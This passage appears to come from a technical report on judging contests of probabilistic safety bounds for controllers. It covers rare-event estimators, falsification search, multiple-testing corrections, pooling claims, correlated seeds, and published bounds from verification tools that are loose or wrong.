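The organiser can test an estimator on systems whose p is known. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) reports such a test from QComp 2023, a competition for tools that analyse probabilistic models. Five tools estimated the probabilities of rare events in seven models of queues, chemical reactions and failing computer systems, and had 1 to 30 minutes for each problem.

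DFTRES, which uses importance sampling, gave by far the most precise estimate of the probability that a certain queue overflows before it next empties. Its figure of 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ was correct and had a tiny margin of error. But it badly underestimated the probability that the same queue overflows at any time within a fixed period. The true value was 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, and after running for 30 minutes DFTRES gave 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ with a 95% margin of 0.5 × 10⁻⁸. Two splitting tools, FIG and MODES, estimated this second probability correctly.

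MODES had trouble with a chemical model whose reference value was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Its estimate rose from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ after one minute to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ after thirty, while its margin of error shrank from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁸. The reference value is approximate, so the error may be smaller than it looks. On the computer systems, FIG and MODES fell back on plain simulation because those systems fail after very few events, leaving hardly any intermediate stages for thresholds. An estimator can therefore do well on one problem and fail on a closely related one, and a narrow interval is not evidence that it has worked.

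### Searching for failures

An organiser who wants to know whether a bound fails anywhere can search for violations directly, which engineers call falsification. The tools in ARCH-COMP's falsification category work mainly by optimisation. Khandait and colleagues explain that a tool runs a simulation, measures how close it came to breaking the rule, and adjusts the starting state or inputs to bring the next one closer. In a benchmark with an F-16 fighter, the tools can vary only the initial roll, pitch and yaw, and they search for a combination from which the aircraft hits the ground within 15 seconds. One tool, ARIsTEO, saves time on slow simulators by searching a faster approximate model first and then checking any violations it finds on the original.

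Search is most valuable when a failure requires several unlikely events to coincide. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) analyses failures that need both a rare input and a rare response to it. If each has a probability of 0.001, random testing takes about a million runs on average to produce one failure. A search can reduce that number by looking for the dangerous input first.

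The share of violations in a search can't be used to estimate p, because the episodes were chosen for being dangerous. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a learned program adds noise to a simulated driving scene in which a truck cuts in front of the car. When the researchers moved the cut-in point by 5 metres in either direction, all 100 test episodes still ended in collision. This is strong evidence that the failure does not depend on one exact distance, but it doesn't mean that the car usually crashes when a truck cuts in. The researchers also grouped 300 failures into three kinds, which is the information an organiser needs to build a proposal with a component for each kind.

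### Fresh episodes from the states found

The organiser can test a claim by keeping the starting state that the search found and drawing new disturbances from the test environment, since replaying the old ones would only reproduce the same violation. In the example with two rare conditions, fresh episodes from the dangerous starting state break the rule with probability 0.001. If the entrant had claimed b = 10⁻⁶ for every starting state, a single violation in 3,000 fresh episodes would refute the claim, and a batch of that size would contain at least one violation 95% of the time.

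When judges retest a state because a search found a violation there, they must not count that violation in the test. Suppose b = 0.001 is exactly right for every starting state, and a search tries 10,000 of them once each. It will find about ten violations by chance. Suppose the judges then run 50 new episodes from each of those ten states. If they also count the original violation, each state has at least one violation in 51 episodes, which is enough to refute the bound at α = 0.05. They would wrongly refute it for all ten states. If they count only the new episodes, each state has about a 5% chance of a false refutation. The judges should also divide α among the states they retest.

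To refute a bound on the average over all starting states, the organiser has to find a whole region of bad states, not just one, and know how often the test environment starts there. If the region accounts for 1% of starts, an average bound of 10⁻⁶ allows a violation probability of at most 10⁻⁴ inside it. Testing the 10⁻⁴ limit with fresh episodes from the region takes about a hundredth as many episodes as testing the original bound.

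*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) shows how to keep exploration separate from testing. The researchers trained three controllers to reach a goal without incurring a safety cost. They used a pilot with 16 random seeds to decide what should count as success, then fixed 256 new seeds before the evaluation and checked that none had appeared in earlier work. All six configurations passed, but they only had to show a success probability above 0.5. Even 256 episodes without a violation could not confirm a violation bound below about 0.012.

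### When one violation is enough

A single violation found by a search can refute a claim without further testing. If the entrant claimed that no permitted disturbance can cause a violation, any permitted episode that ends in one is a counterexample. If nothing else in the system is random, such an episode also refutes any bound b below 1 that is supposed to hold for every starting state and against the worst permitted disturbances, because repeating its starting state and disturbances always reproduces the violation.

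The violating disturbances may also be more probable than the bound allows. In the three-gust example, a search needs to find only one sequence that causes a crash. That sequence has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so p is at least that large and b = 10⁻⁷ is wrong. This argument works when disturbances take separate values, like gust or no gust. If they vary continuously, any exact sequence has probability zero, and the judges have to show that a range of similar disturbances also causes violations.

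### Rules for a contest

Before anyone submits a claim, the organiser should publish the smallest bound the contest can test, the factor by which a bound must be too low for the test to detect the error, and the test's power. When episodes are run without importance sampling or splitting, the smallest testable bound follows from the number of episodes. No such formula covers those two methods, so the organiser should try the estimator on systems whose violation rates are known. The smallest testable bound is then the lowest rate at which the estimator, within the contest's budget, still detects bounds that are too low by the published factor.

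The estimator should also be public before the test, including its proposal or thresholds, the number of runs and the method for calculating intervals. The practice systems should include one with two unrelated kinds of failure and one that fails suddenly. If the organiser repeats the estimate 200 times, a sound 95% interval will miss the true p about ten times. It would miss 16 or more times in only about 4% of such sets of 200, so 16 misses would be a good reason to reject the method.

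Even a method that passes can overlook a failure in a new controller, so part of the budget should go to plain episodes. For the drone that crashes in wind from either side, a million plain episodes would have an 88% chance of producing two or more crashes. That chance would be only 3% if the importance-sampling estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ were right.

Entrants should not choose the proposal for their own controllers, because a proposal that avoids the dangerous disturbances would make almost any bound look good. Their rivals can safely suggest proposals and starting states, because the betting test is valid for any proposal fixed in advance and rivals have an incentive to look for real failures.

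If the test can resolve bounds only down to 10⁻⁶ and an entrant submits a proof of a 10⁻¹² bound, the judges should score the bound as 10⁻⁶ and publish the 10⁻¹² figure as untested.

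## Judging many claims together

A contest with 20 entrants and 10 tasks has 200 claimed bounds to test. Suppose every bound b equals the true violation probability p, so all 200 are correct. If the judges test each one at a false-refutation rate of α = 0.05, they will wrongly reject up to 200 × 0.05 = 10 of them on average.

Ten is an upper limit. In the earlier test of b = 0.001 with 1,000 episodes, the actual error rate was only 1.9%. At that rate, the judges would wrongly reject about four bounds on average and have a 98% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one.

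Banks also test many probability claims at once when they check their credit ratings. A bank sorts borrowers into grades, states a default probability for each, and later compares it with the share that defaulted. Döhler (2010) calculates in *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* that 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm, even if every stated probability is accurate.

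### Bonferroni correction and false-discovery control

The refutation test compares α with a tail probability, P(k or more violations, given p = b). This tail probability is a p-value, which is different from the violation probability p. Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, m, and rejects a bound only if its tail probability is at most α/m. By the union bound, the chance of any false refutation is then at most m × α/m = α. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) notes that this argument does not require the tests to be independent.

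With 200 tests, the threshold α/m is 0.00025, and refuting b = 0.001 in 1,000 episodes takes seven violations instead of the four needed for a single test. If the true violation rate is five times the bound, the chance of refuting the bound drops from 74% to 24%. To have a 90% chance of refuting a bound that is half the true rate, the organiser needs roughly 32,000 episodes per task instead of 12,400.

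The number of examples needed rises slowly as tests are added. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, splits an error allowance of 0.05 into 315 parts. Confirming an error rate of at most 5% then takes 171 examples without an error, compared with 59 for a single test.

False-discovery control allows some mistakes but limits their share. The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of refutations that are wrong, counted as zero if there are no refutations. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, give a procedure that keeps it below a chosen level q if the tests are independent:

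- Sort the tail probabilities from smallest to largest.
- Find the largest i for which the i-th tail probability is at most i × q/m.
- Reject the bounds with the i smallest tail probabilities.

"Controlling the False Discovery Rate" applies its new procedure to a trial that made 15 comparisons between two heart-attack treatments. The comparison of deaths had the fourth-smallest tail probability, 0.0095. That is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/15 = 0.0033 but below the new procedure's limit of 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.013, so only the new procedure supports the conclusion that one treatment reduced mortality.

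In the contest, suppose 40 of the 200 bounds are five times too low and the other 160 exactly equal p. All claims are b = 0.001, with 1,000 episodes each. On average, the results would be:

| Rule | Violations that refute a bound | False bounds caught, of 40 | Correct bounds rejected, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, α = 0.05 per test | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 0.05 | usually 5 | 22 | 0.6 |
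| Bonferroni, α = 0.05 overall | 7 | 9.5 | 0.01 |

Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni, relaxes the limit a little after each rejection. It would not help here, because six violations would be enough to refute a bound only after the judges had rejected more than a hundred others.

A larger gain is possible when tasks have different numbers of episodes. Ten episodes cannot refute b = 0.5 at the 0.00025 level, because even ten violations have a tail probability of about 0.001. Bonferroni correction still allots part of α to that test. Döhler tried a version that counts only the errors each test can make. In simulations with 300 borrowers whom a bank had rated too favourably, Bonferroni flagged 0.56 grades on average, Benjamini-Hochberg 0.76 and this version about 1.0. Döhler, Durand and Roquain (2017), in *Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests*, later applied the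 same idea to false-discovery control and proved that it controls the error rate. If all 200 tasks have the same b and the same number of episodes, the Bonferroni threshold stays at seven.

### Disqualifying entrants and ranking them

Bonferroni correction suits disqualification because a wrong verdict seriously harms one entrant, and correct verdicts on the others don't make up for it. Benjamini-Hochberg would also make each verdict depend on the rest of the field. In the contest above, six violations would refute a bound only if at least three claims had six or more, and five violations would refute it only if at least 15 claims had five or more. Fifteen bounds set far too low elsewhere in the contest would therefore lower every entrant's threshold to five.

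False-discovery control is usually better for a ranking in which an entrant loses some points for each refuted claim. It catches more than twice as many false bounds in the example, and an occasional wrong refutation has little effect on a score built from many claims. However, the 5% applies to the contest as a whole, so most of the errors may fall on one entrant. If somebody will use the winning controller, the stricter standard is appropriate because, as *StepCOPS* (2026) argues, controlling the false discovery rate does not protect the single option that is finally selected.

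An organiser ranking entrants by their observed violation rates must correct for a different set of tests, the comparisons between pairs of entrants. With 20 entrants, there are 190 pairs. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) rank robot policies with a method that settles some comparisons first and reassigns their error allowance to those still open. With four policies, this took about half as many hardware trials as Bonferroni. The advantage was much smaller on synthetic data with 20 policies and at most 500 trials each, where their method settled 182 of the 190 pairs and Bonferroni settled 175. Policies that the data cannot separate remain tied. After 5,106 trials of seven policies, the top five were still tied, although the public leaderboard's usual method ranked all seven in order.

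### Pooling one entrant's claims

Testing claims one at a time can miss an entrant whose bounds are all slightly too low. If task i has n_i episodes and a correct bound b_i, its expected number of violations is at most n_i b_i. The expected total is therefore at most

n₁b₁ + n₂b₂ + … + n_m b_m.

Take an entrant with 50 claims of 0.001 and 1,000 episodes for each. If all the bounds are correct, the expected total is at most 50. Suppose the judges count 70, with one violation in each of 30 tasks and two in each of the other 20. No single task comes close to refuting its bound. But if p were 0.001 throughout, the probability of 70 or more violations in 50,000 independent episodes would be

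P(K ≥ 70) = Σ C(50,000, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(50,000 − k) ≈ 0.0043,

summing over k from 70 upwards. This is about one chance in 230, so it is strong evidence that at least one of the bounds is too low. It does not show which.

The calculation also works if the bounds differ. *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) describes a result from 1956: among sums of independent yes-or-no trials with the same expected total, the total is most spread out when every trial has the same probability. The judges can therefore put the average bound into the binomial formula, and for any count at least one above the expected total, the answer will not understate the tail probability. For a quick check by hand, *Bounded size bias coupling* (2013) gives a formula that uses only the expected total a and the observed total x:

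P(K ≥ x) ≤ (a/x)^x × e^(x − a).

With a = 50 and x = 70 this comes to 0.029, nearly seven times the exact figure.

At α = 0.05, the pooled test rejects the set of claims if there are 63 or more violations. If every p is 0.0015, which is 50% above the claimed value, the test rejects 93% of the time. At the same rates, fifty separate tests with Bonferroni correction would have about a 20% chance of refuting at least one bound. Pooling also leaves fewer tests to correct for, since the organiser needs one per entrant instead of one per task.

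### How loose bounds hide false ones

An entrant can pass the pooled test with some bounds that are far too low if the others are loose. Suppose 45 of the 50 claims of 0.001 are ten times higher than necessary. Those tasks produce 4.5 violations on average, although their bounds allow 45. The other five controllers could each have p = 0.009, nine times the claimed bound, and the expected total would be 49.5, below the 50 allowed by all the claims together.

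Large bounds can also hide violations of small ones. With ten claims of 0.1 and ten of 0.0001, again with 1,000 episodes each, the large claims allow 1,000 violations on average, with a standard deviation of about 30. The small claims allow one in total. If the small claims are all ten times too low, they will produce about ten violations, and the extra nine will be too few to notice in a total of about 1,000. In a separate test of the small claims, ten or more violations would have a probability of about one in nine million if the bounds were correct.

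Grouping claims before pooling them can keep opposite errors from cancelling out. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, groups forecasts by how certain they are, since a forecaster may be overconfident when it reports low uncertainty and too cautious elsewhere. Contest judges can group claims by the size of b, and can group starting states by region, to reveal a controller that is safe on straight roads but dangerous on bends. The groups contain different episodes, so their tests are independent if the episodes are, and Bonferroni correction is then only slightly conservative. The organiser has to fix the groups before seeing the results, and too many groups would leave each with the small sample that pooling was meant to avoid.

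Another approach is to set aside the claims that look loose. Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, consider 100 tests, of which two have a tail probability of 0.001 and the rest are close to 1. Bonferroni gives a combined tail probability of 0.1, and Fisher's method, which multiplies the tail probabilities, gives 1. They discard every value above 0.5 and divide the rest by 0.5 to allow for the selection. This leaves two values of 0.002, for which Bonferroni gives 0.004 and Fisher's method gives 0.00005.

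With violation counts, the cut-off must be a tail probability that the test can produce. For b = 0.001 and 1,000 episodes, the judges could use 0.264, the tail probability of two violations. They would then keep only tasks with at least two violations and divide each tail probability by 0.264. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the same tasks but exaggerate the evidence, because the judges would divide by too large a number.

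### Calibration for upper limits

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Rain on either 10% or 50% of those days would indicate poor calibration. An upper bound is wrong only if it is too low, so bounds are well calibrated if violations are no more frequent than claimed.

Ordinary calibration tests penalize caution as well as overconfidence, so they can reject a safe entrant in a safety contest. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* describes for banks, takes the squared difference between the predicted and observed number of failures in each group, divides it by the predicted variance and adds up the results. Suppose an entrant makes ten claims of 0.01 and has no violations in 1,000 episodes of each. Every claim contributes 10²/9.9 = 10.1, for a total of 101, when exact predictions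 would give about 10. The test would firmly reject this entrant even though its controllers never failed. Valentin recommends one-sided tests for this reason, so that only overconfidence counts against a forecaster. The scoring rule should deal with excess caution.

Very large tests need some tolerance as well. With 50 claims of 0.001 and a million episodes each, correct bounds allow 50,000 violations on average. A total of 50,500 is only 1% higher, but the probability of a total at least that high is about 0.013. Valentin suggests fixing an acceptable error in advance, typically 0.01 to 0.05, but those figures are for forecasts of ordinary events and would be useless for a bound of 0.001. A contest could instead set the tolerance as a percentage, and reject a set of claims only if the count would be improbable even if every bound were 10% higher.

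### Claims stated with confidence 1 − δ

When entrants derive bounds from data, the judges should compare the share of wrong bounds to δ. If an entrant submits 100 bounds with δ = 0.01, each from its own data, the judges should expect about one to be wrong if the method works as claimed. Four or more would be wrong only 1.8% of the time.

The judges see only which bounds their tests refute, so they can't be certain which are wrong. A test may refute a bound because the bound is wrong, which has probability at most δ, or because the test made a mistake, which has probability at most α. With δ = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the judges should expect at most 1.1 refutations in 100 claims. The probability of four or more is at most about 2.5%, so that many would be fair evidence against the method.

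If an entrant derives 50 bounds from one dataset, a single unlucky sample may make all 50 wrong. The entrant can avoid this problem by claiming that all the bounds hold together with confidence 1 − δ, though one wrong bound then makes that claim false. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe how algorithms that learn a model from samples achieve this joint confidence by dividing δ equally among all the probabilities they estimate.

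The judges also need to know how many bounds an entrant computed. With δ = 0.05, an entrant who makes 100 attempts may get five wrong bounds. Wrong bounds are too low, so if the entrant submits only the ten lowest, all five may be among them. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) examines a milder case, a method that issues a certificate only when the data support one. In one simulated setting with δ = 0.10, the method issued certificates in 56% of attempts, and 0.3% of those certificates were wrong. The paper used simulation because real test sets were too small to show whether a certificate was wrong.

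### Episodes that share a seed or a scenario

All these calculations, except the union bound, assume independence somewhere. Suppose the organiser draws 100 wind patterns and runs ten episodes with each, and that the wind alone decides whether a controller fails. If b = p = 0.001, the bound is correct and one pattern in 1,000 makes the controller fail. The test has a 9.5% chance of including such a pattern, which causes ten violations and wrongly refutes the bound. If the episodes were independent, the false-refutation rate would be 1.9%. Raising the threshold to seven violations, as the Bonferroni correction requires, leaves the rate at 9.5%, when it would be below 0.01% with independent episodes.

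A record with no violations is also weaker evidence than it seems. If p is 0.01, ten times the claim, the test includes no fatal pattern 37% of the time, whereas a thousand independent episodes would pass without a violation only 0.004% of the time.

A shared scenario usually influences an episode's outcome without deciding it. If n episodes are divided into groups of g that share a scenario, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the violation rate is about as uncertain as it would be with n/(1 + (g − 1)ρ) independent episodes. With ten episodes per scenario and ρ = 0.2, a thousand episodes estimate the rate about as precisely as 360 independent ones.

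Even a weak correlation matters if it links every episode. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* gives the example of 1,000 borrowers, a claimed default probability of 1%, and 19 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the probability of 19 or more defaults is 0.7%. In a model where the state of the economy links all borrowers with a correlation of 5%, it is 11.1%. For this reason, Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, considers the binomial test unreliable for loans.

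Random seeds can link tasks in the same way. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a robotics paper, uses fixed seeds for the starting conditions in simulation and pools results across tasks, but notes that the pooled outcomes are not strictly independent. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) states that exact binomial error rates may not hold if an evaluator repeats seeds on the same task. In the extreme case, the 50 tasks in the pooled example all use the same 1,000 seeds, and each seed has the same outcome in every task. Two seeds that lead to violations then produce 100 violations in total, and the chance of 70 or more rises from 0.43% to 26%.

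The simplest solution is to give every episode of an entrant its own seed and scenario. If scenarios are hard to produce, the judges can treat each scenario as a single observation. A betting test can use the share of a scenario's episodes that end in a violation, because the average share is still at most b if the bound is correct. Banks can similarly treat each year's default rate as one observation and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between years, but this needs more than a handful of years. In simulations in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, a test based on five years of data and meant to reject a correct claim 1% of the time did so about 2% of the time.

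Using the same scenarios for different entrants is much less of a problem, and it makes comparisons fairer. Each entrant's own test and the Bonferroni correction remain valid, though wrong refutations will tend to cluster. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee may weaken. Döhler cites a result that covers any form of dependence, in which the limit on the false discovery rate for m claims is multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 200 claims that factor is about 5.9, so an organiser who wants a guaranteed 5% limit would have to set q to about 0.0085.

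## How loose and how wrong published bounds have been

A contest should weigh tightness against correctness according to how bounds err in practice. Some published bounds are within 10% of the simulated failure rate, others are thousands of times too high, and a few are too low. Many papers certify the probability of success, which may include reaching a target as well as staying safe. For these papers, the bound on failure is one minus the certified figure.

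### One tool on six problems

Looseness is easiest to see when a tool computes both a lower and an upper limit. In ARCH-COMP 2025, IntervalMDP.jl calculated a guaranteed minimum probability of success for each starting cell, then a maximum for the same controller. The table gives averages over all cells from Abate and colleagues, where the upper limit is the lower limit plus the reported gap. The cells within a problem are equal in size, so the averages also bound the probability of success for a start drawn uniformly at random from the region.

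| Problem | Variables | Cells | Average lower limit on success | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot | 2 | 1,681 | 0.9998 | 1.0000 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 0.2919 | 0.9289 |
| Anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 0.3431 | 1.0000 |
| Building | 4 | 1,225 | 0.0620 | 0.3087 |
| Building | 7 | 4,915,200 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | above 0.9999 |
| Vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 0 | not reported |

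The patrol robot has to reach a square target without hitting an obstacle or leaving its arena. The upper and lower limits on its failure probability are only 0.0002 apart, but the upper limit, 0.0002, could still be many times too high. If the robot aims at the middle of the target, noise carries it out of the arena about four times in a million moves, so the true failure probability may be closer to 0.00001.

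A low guarantee is not always loose. In the four-variable building, the controller's average probability of success is at most 0.31, so it fails at least 69% of the time on average. The failure bound of 0.94 is therefore at most 1.36 times the true average failure rate.

### Where the looseness comes from

For each cell and control setting, IntervalMDP.jl computes the lowest and highest probability of moving to every other cell, across all points in the starting cell. It then uses the least favourable combination at every step, although a real system is rarely at the worst point of every cell it passes through.

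This assumption widens the gap more when one step spreads a cell far relative to the noise. A patrol-robot cell is 0.5 wide and keeps that width, because a move shifts every point in it equally. The noise in this problem has a standard deviation of 0.87, so all the points in a cell have similar prospects. The equations of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, stretch some cells. Near the corner of the safe region, one step spreads a cell 0.2 wide over about 1.3, roughly three times the standard deviation of that system's noise. Points in that cell then have very different prospects, and the tool has to apply the worst case to all of them, so the gap can be wide even in a problem with only two variables.

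Long episodes loosen the bounds further. Suppose the chance of failing in the next step ranges from 0.001 to 0.02 within a cell and averages 0.005 along real trajectories. Over ten steps, the system stays safe with probability 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951, but a tool that assumes the highest failure chance at every step can guarantee only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817. Over 100 steps, the figures are 0.606 and 0.133. The patrol robot avoids this effect, even though its task has no time limit, because it can usually try again after missing the target.

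AMYTISS, another grid-based tool, gave a maximum probability of 0.81 for the same robot with cells of the same size. That figure may be a good estimate for a different problem, because AMYTISS analyses episodes of limited length, and Abate and colleagues do not give the length. A single move lands in the target with probability at most 0.565, so a controller starting outside the target can reach it within two moves with probability at most 0.811. When AMYTISS used a coarser grid for both positions and control settings, its figure fell to 0.65.

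Fine grids become impractical as the number of variables grows. Dividing each of the vehicle's seven variables into 41 parts, as was done for the robot's two, would take about 195 billion cells. The tool instead used five to seven parts per variable, which made the cells four units wide in each position coordinate. No cell fitted entirely inside the target, so the tool could not guarantee arrival from any starting point and returned zero after about 31 hours of computing. A finer grid, or one aligned with the target, might have given a positive figure for the same vehicle.

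Some tools avoid this by reducing the number of variables. SySCoRe approximates the seven-variable building with a two-variable model, divides that model into nine million cells, and accounts for the approximation error. In 71 seconds it certified a success probability of 0.973 from the best starting state, whereas IntervalMDP.jl could not certify even 10⁻¹⁰. The task in both cases was to keep one room within half a degree of 20 for six steps, although the two tools may have used different equations. If the equations were the same, SySCoRe's failure bound for this task would be 0.027 and IntervalMDP.jl's almost 1.

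SySCoRe's results also vary with its settings. Omitting one refinement doubled the failure bound for the four-variable building from 0.027 to 0.054. Lengthening the episode raised the bound from 0.027 to 0.042, and lengthening it again raised the bound to 0.153. Some of that increase reflects a real rise in risk, because a longer episode gives the temperature more time to drift out of range. But much of it is probably looseness, because the second increase is much larger than the first, and the seven-variable building's bound rose only to 0.046 over the same extensions.

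Barrier certificates need no grid, but the form of the function limits what they can prove. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that must reach a target before leaving a disc. One set of conditions certified success probabilities of 0.15 with a polynomial of degree 8, 0.50 with degree 10 and 0.65 with degree 16. An older set failed for all three pairs of probability and degree. The older conditions require a positive probability of staying in the safe region forever, which is impossible if noise eventually pushes every trajectory out, even when the system has a good chance of reaching its target first.

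### Certified bounds beside simulated rates

*Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) reports some of the closest agreement between certificates and simulation. In two examples with two variables each, Xue certified success probabilities of 0.83 and 0.55. He then simulated 10,000 runs from each of 10,000 starting states, and the lowest success rate from any state was 0.8445 in the first example and 0.5815 in the second.

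The certificates became tighter as Xue raised the degree of the polynomial. In the second example, with the best setting of another parameter, he could certify 0.40 at degrees 8 to 14, 0.50 at degree 16 and 0.55 at degree 18. He tried four thresholds per example, and 0.83 and 0.55 were the highest, so the method may be able to certify higher ones.

Two features of the simulations make the certificates look tighter than they are. First, the lowest of 10,000 noisy success rates usually underestimates the lowest true success probability. If every starting state had the same success probability, the minimum would fall about 0.014 below it in the first example and 0.019 in the second. Second, Xue stopped each run after 1,000 steps, although the certificates set no time limit, so runs that would have succeeded later were not counted as successes. The grid of starting states may also have missed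 the worst one, which would make the certificates look looser than they are.

Wu and colleagues compared two methods on a predator-prey model, where the system has to stay inside a disc for one step. The first method uses the model's equations to search for a single polynomial. Its guaranteed safety probability drops quickly to zero near the edge of the disc, probably because the polynomial has to meet conditions both inside and outside the disc. The second method uses sampled transitions and a function defined separately inside and outside the disc. For one state, the first method guaranteed a safety probability of 0.0000 and the second guaranteed 0.2993, while simulation gave 0.4448.

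The equations give almost the same probability at (−0.8, −0.5), where the sample trajectories begin. From there the first variable stays at −0.8, and the second becomes 0.65 − 0.5d, with d drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The system stays inside the disc if d is at least 0.1, which has probability 0.45. But the 0.2993 is a weaker claim than the zero, because the sampled method's limits may fail for up to about 5% of states.

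The table gives these results as failure probabilities. The last row is another of Wu and colleagues' examples, in which they simulated 1,000 steps from each of a million states and saw no failure.

| Example | Certified failure bound | Simulated failure rate | Bound divided by rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue, first example | 0.17 | 0.156 | 1.09 |
| Xue, second example | 0.45 | 0.419 | 1.08 |
| Wu and colleagues, predator-prey, known equations | 1.00 | 0.555 | 1.80 |
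| Wu and colleagues, predator-prey, sampled data | 0.70 | 0.555 | 1.26 |
| Wu and colleagues, weak noise, sampled data | about 0.01 | 0 | over 3,000 |

For the last ratio, each starting state counts as one observation, so the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate is about three in a million.

The ratios in the first four rows are small partly because the failure rates are high. If a controller fails 55% of the time, even the vacuous bound b = 1 is only 1.8 times the failure rate. The only row with rare failures has a ratio in the thousands. Safety contests will mostly deal with rare failures, so the close agreement in Xue's examples is unlikely to be typical.

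Limited data can also keep a bound high. In the weak-noise example, with 1,000 observed transitions, one of Wu and colleagues' methods could guarantee only that 80% of states had a safety probability of at least 0.80. With about 15,000 transitions from the same system, it could guarantee that 95% of states had a safety probability of at least 0.95.

### Upper limits below the true rate

Some of the clearest errors are in the limits from Part-X, a falsification tool that estimates what share of permitted inputs break a rule. One rule for a car's automatic transmission requires the car to stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With constrained inputs, Part-X found violations of this rule in all ten trials, after 66.5 simulations on average, and the organisers' program confirmed every violation. Yet Khandait and colleagues list Part-X's 95% upper limit on the violating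 share as exactly zero.

Random search broke the same rule after 74.1 simulations on average. It found ten violations in 741 simulations, so probably about 1.3% of inputs violate the rule, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.3%. This comparison assumes both searches drew from the same set of inputs. Both followed the competition rules, which allow the throttle and brake to jump at most once every five seconds, but Khandait and colleagues do not state how many segments the random search used. The 1.3% may therefore not apply exactly to Part-X's inputs.

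The five-car benchmark allows a better comparison because its rules fix the input format at 20 five-second segments. The table shows the results for constrained inputs.

| Rule | Part-X's 95% limits on the violating share | Random-search runs that found a violation | Average simulations in those runs | Share implied by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 28% to 89% | 10 of 10 | 16.4 | 6.1% |
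| CC2 | 23% to 100% | 10 of 10 | 12.4 | 8.1% |
| CC3 | 12% to 100% | 10 of 10 | 19.6 | 5.1% |
| CC4 | 0% to 0% | 0 of 10 | none | 0% |
| CC5 | 21% to 59% | 10 of 10 | 37.4 | 2.7% |
| CCx | 0% to 0% | 6 of 10 | 396.7 | 0.07% |

The CCx estimate counts 1,500 simulations, the competition's limit, for each of the four runs that found no violation. Random search found violations in the other six runs, which would almost never happen if the violating inputs were isolated points. Those inputs must therefore make up a positive share of the input space, so Part-X's bound of zero for CCx is wrong. The bound of zero for CC4 is also doubtful, since other tools found violations that the organisers' program confirmed.

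For the other four rules, Part-X's lower limits are too high. CC3 comes closest to agreement, but if 12% of inputs really broke that rule, random search would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing as many simulations as it did. The upper limits for these rules are correct but 12 to 22 times higher than the random-search estimate. Part-X therefore produced both loose and false upper limits with the same settings.

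The way Part-X calculates the limits may explain this. It divides the space of inputs into regions and simulates some points in each. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how close other inputs would come to breaking the rule. A Monte Carlo calculation is set to run 20 rounds of 500 evaluations. That is far more than the maximum of 2,000 simulations, so these evaluations almost certainly use the fitted model instead of the simulator. The limits can therefore be accurate only if the fitted model is accurate, although Khandait and colleagues say the method assumes only that closeness to violation is a locally continuous function of the input. With a throttle and a brake setting in each of 20 segments, an input has 40 dimensions, and 2,000 points cover such a space very thinly.

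If 2,000 random inputs produced no violation, a 95% upper limit based on counting would still be about 0.15%. Organisers can therefore treat an upper limit of exactly zero from a finite number of simulations as a warning sign, unless the entrant also supplies a proof.

Small errors are much harder to detect. Abate and colleagues compare several tools on a rare event in a sewage system during rain, for four sizes of buffer tank. For two of the sizes, the upper bound from a tool called ProbReach is lower than the probability calculated by another tool, hpnmg:

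- 1.48 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.54 × 10⁻⁴
- 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ against 9.73 × 10⁻⁷.

The estimated numerical errors of hpnmg are far smaller than these differences, so at least one of the tools is probably wrong. Simulation was too imprecise to resolve the disagreement, since even the most precise estimates had margins of about 10% or 7%. Detecting an error as small as the first one with 90% power would take about 36 million plain episodes.

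Abate and colleagues report that PRoTECT guaranteed a safety probability of 0.999 for two versions of a room-heating problem, but the barrier constants in the printed certificates give a vacuous failure bound of about 34. The printed value of γ is probably missing a power of ten.

Xue's proofs require a region that contains every state the system can reach in one step from the safe set. In his first example, that region is the disc x² + y² ≤ 1.1. But from (0, 1), the strongest permitted disturbance takes y to 1.105, so y² is about 1.22. In the second example, the limit on x² + y² is 3, but the system can go from (−0.866, 0.5) to a point where the sum is about 3.11. The certificates do not restrict the polynomial outside these regions, so as printed they do not prove the claimed bounds. The bounds may still be correct, because the simulated success rates are higher, so a contest that only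 counted violations would not reveal the problem. Larger regions might repair the proofs.

A flaw in a general theorem can affect every bound that relies on it. Wu and colleagues corrected one invalid theorem, and they also question several papers that apply Chebyshev's inequality to a function chosen using the data. The inequality holds for a function fixed in advance, and they argue that extending it to one chosen using the data needs further justification.

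### How the competitions treated these results

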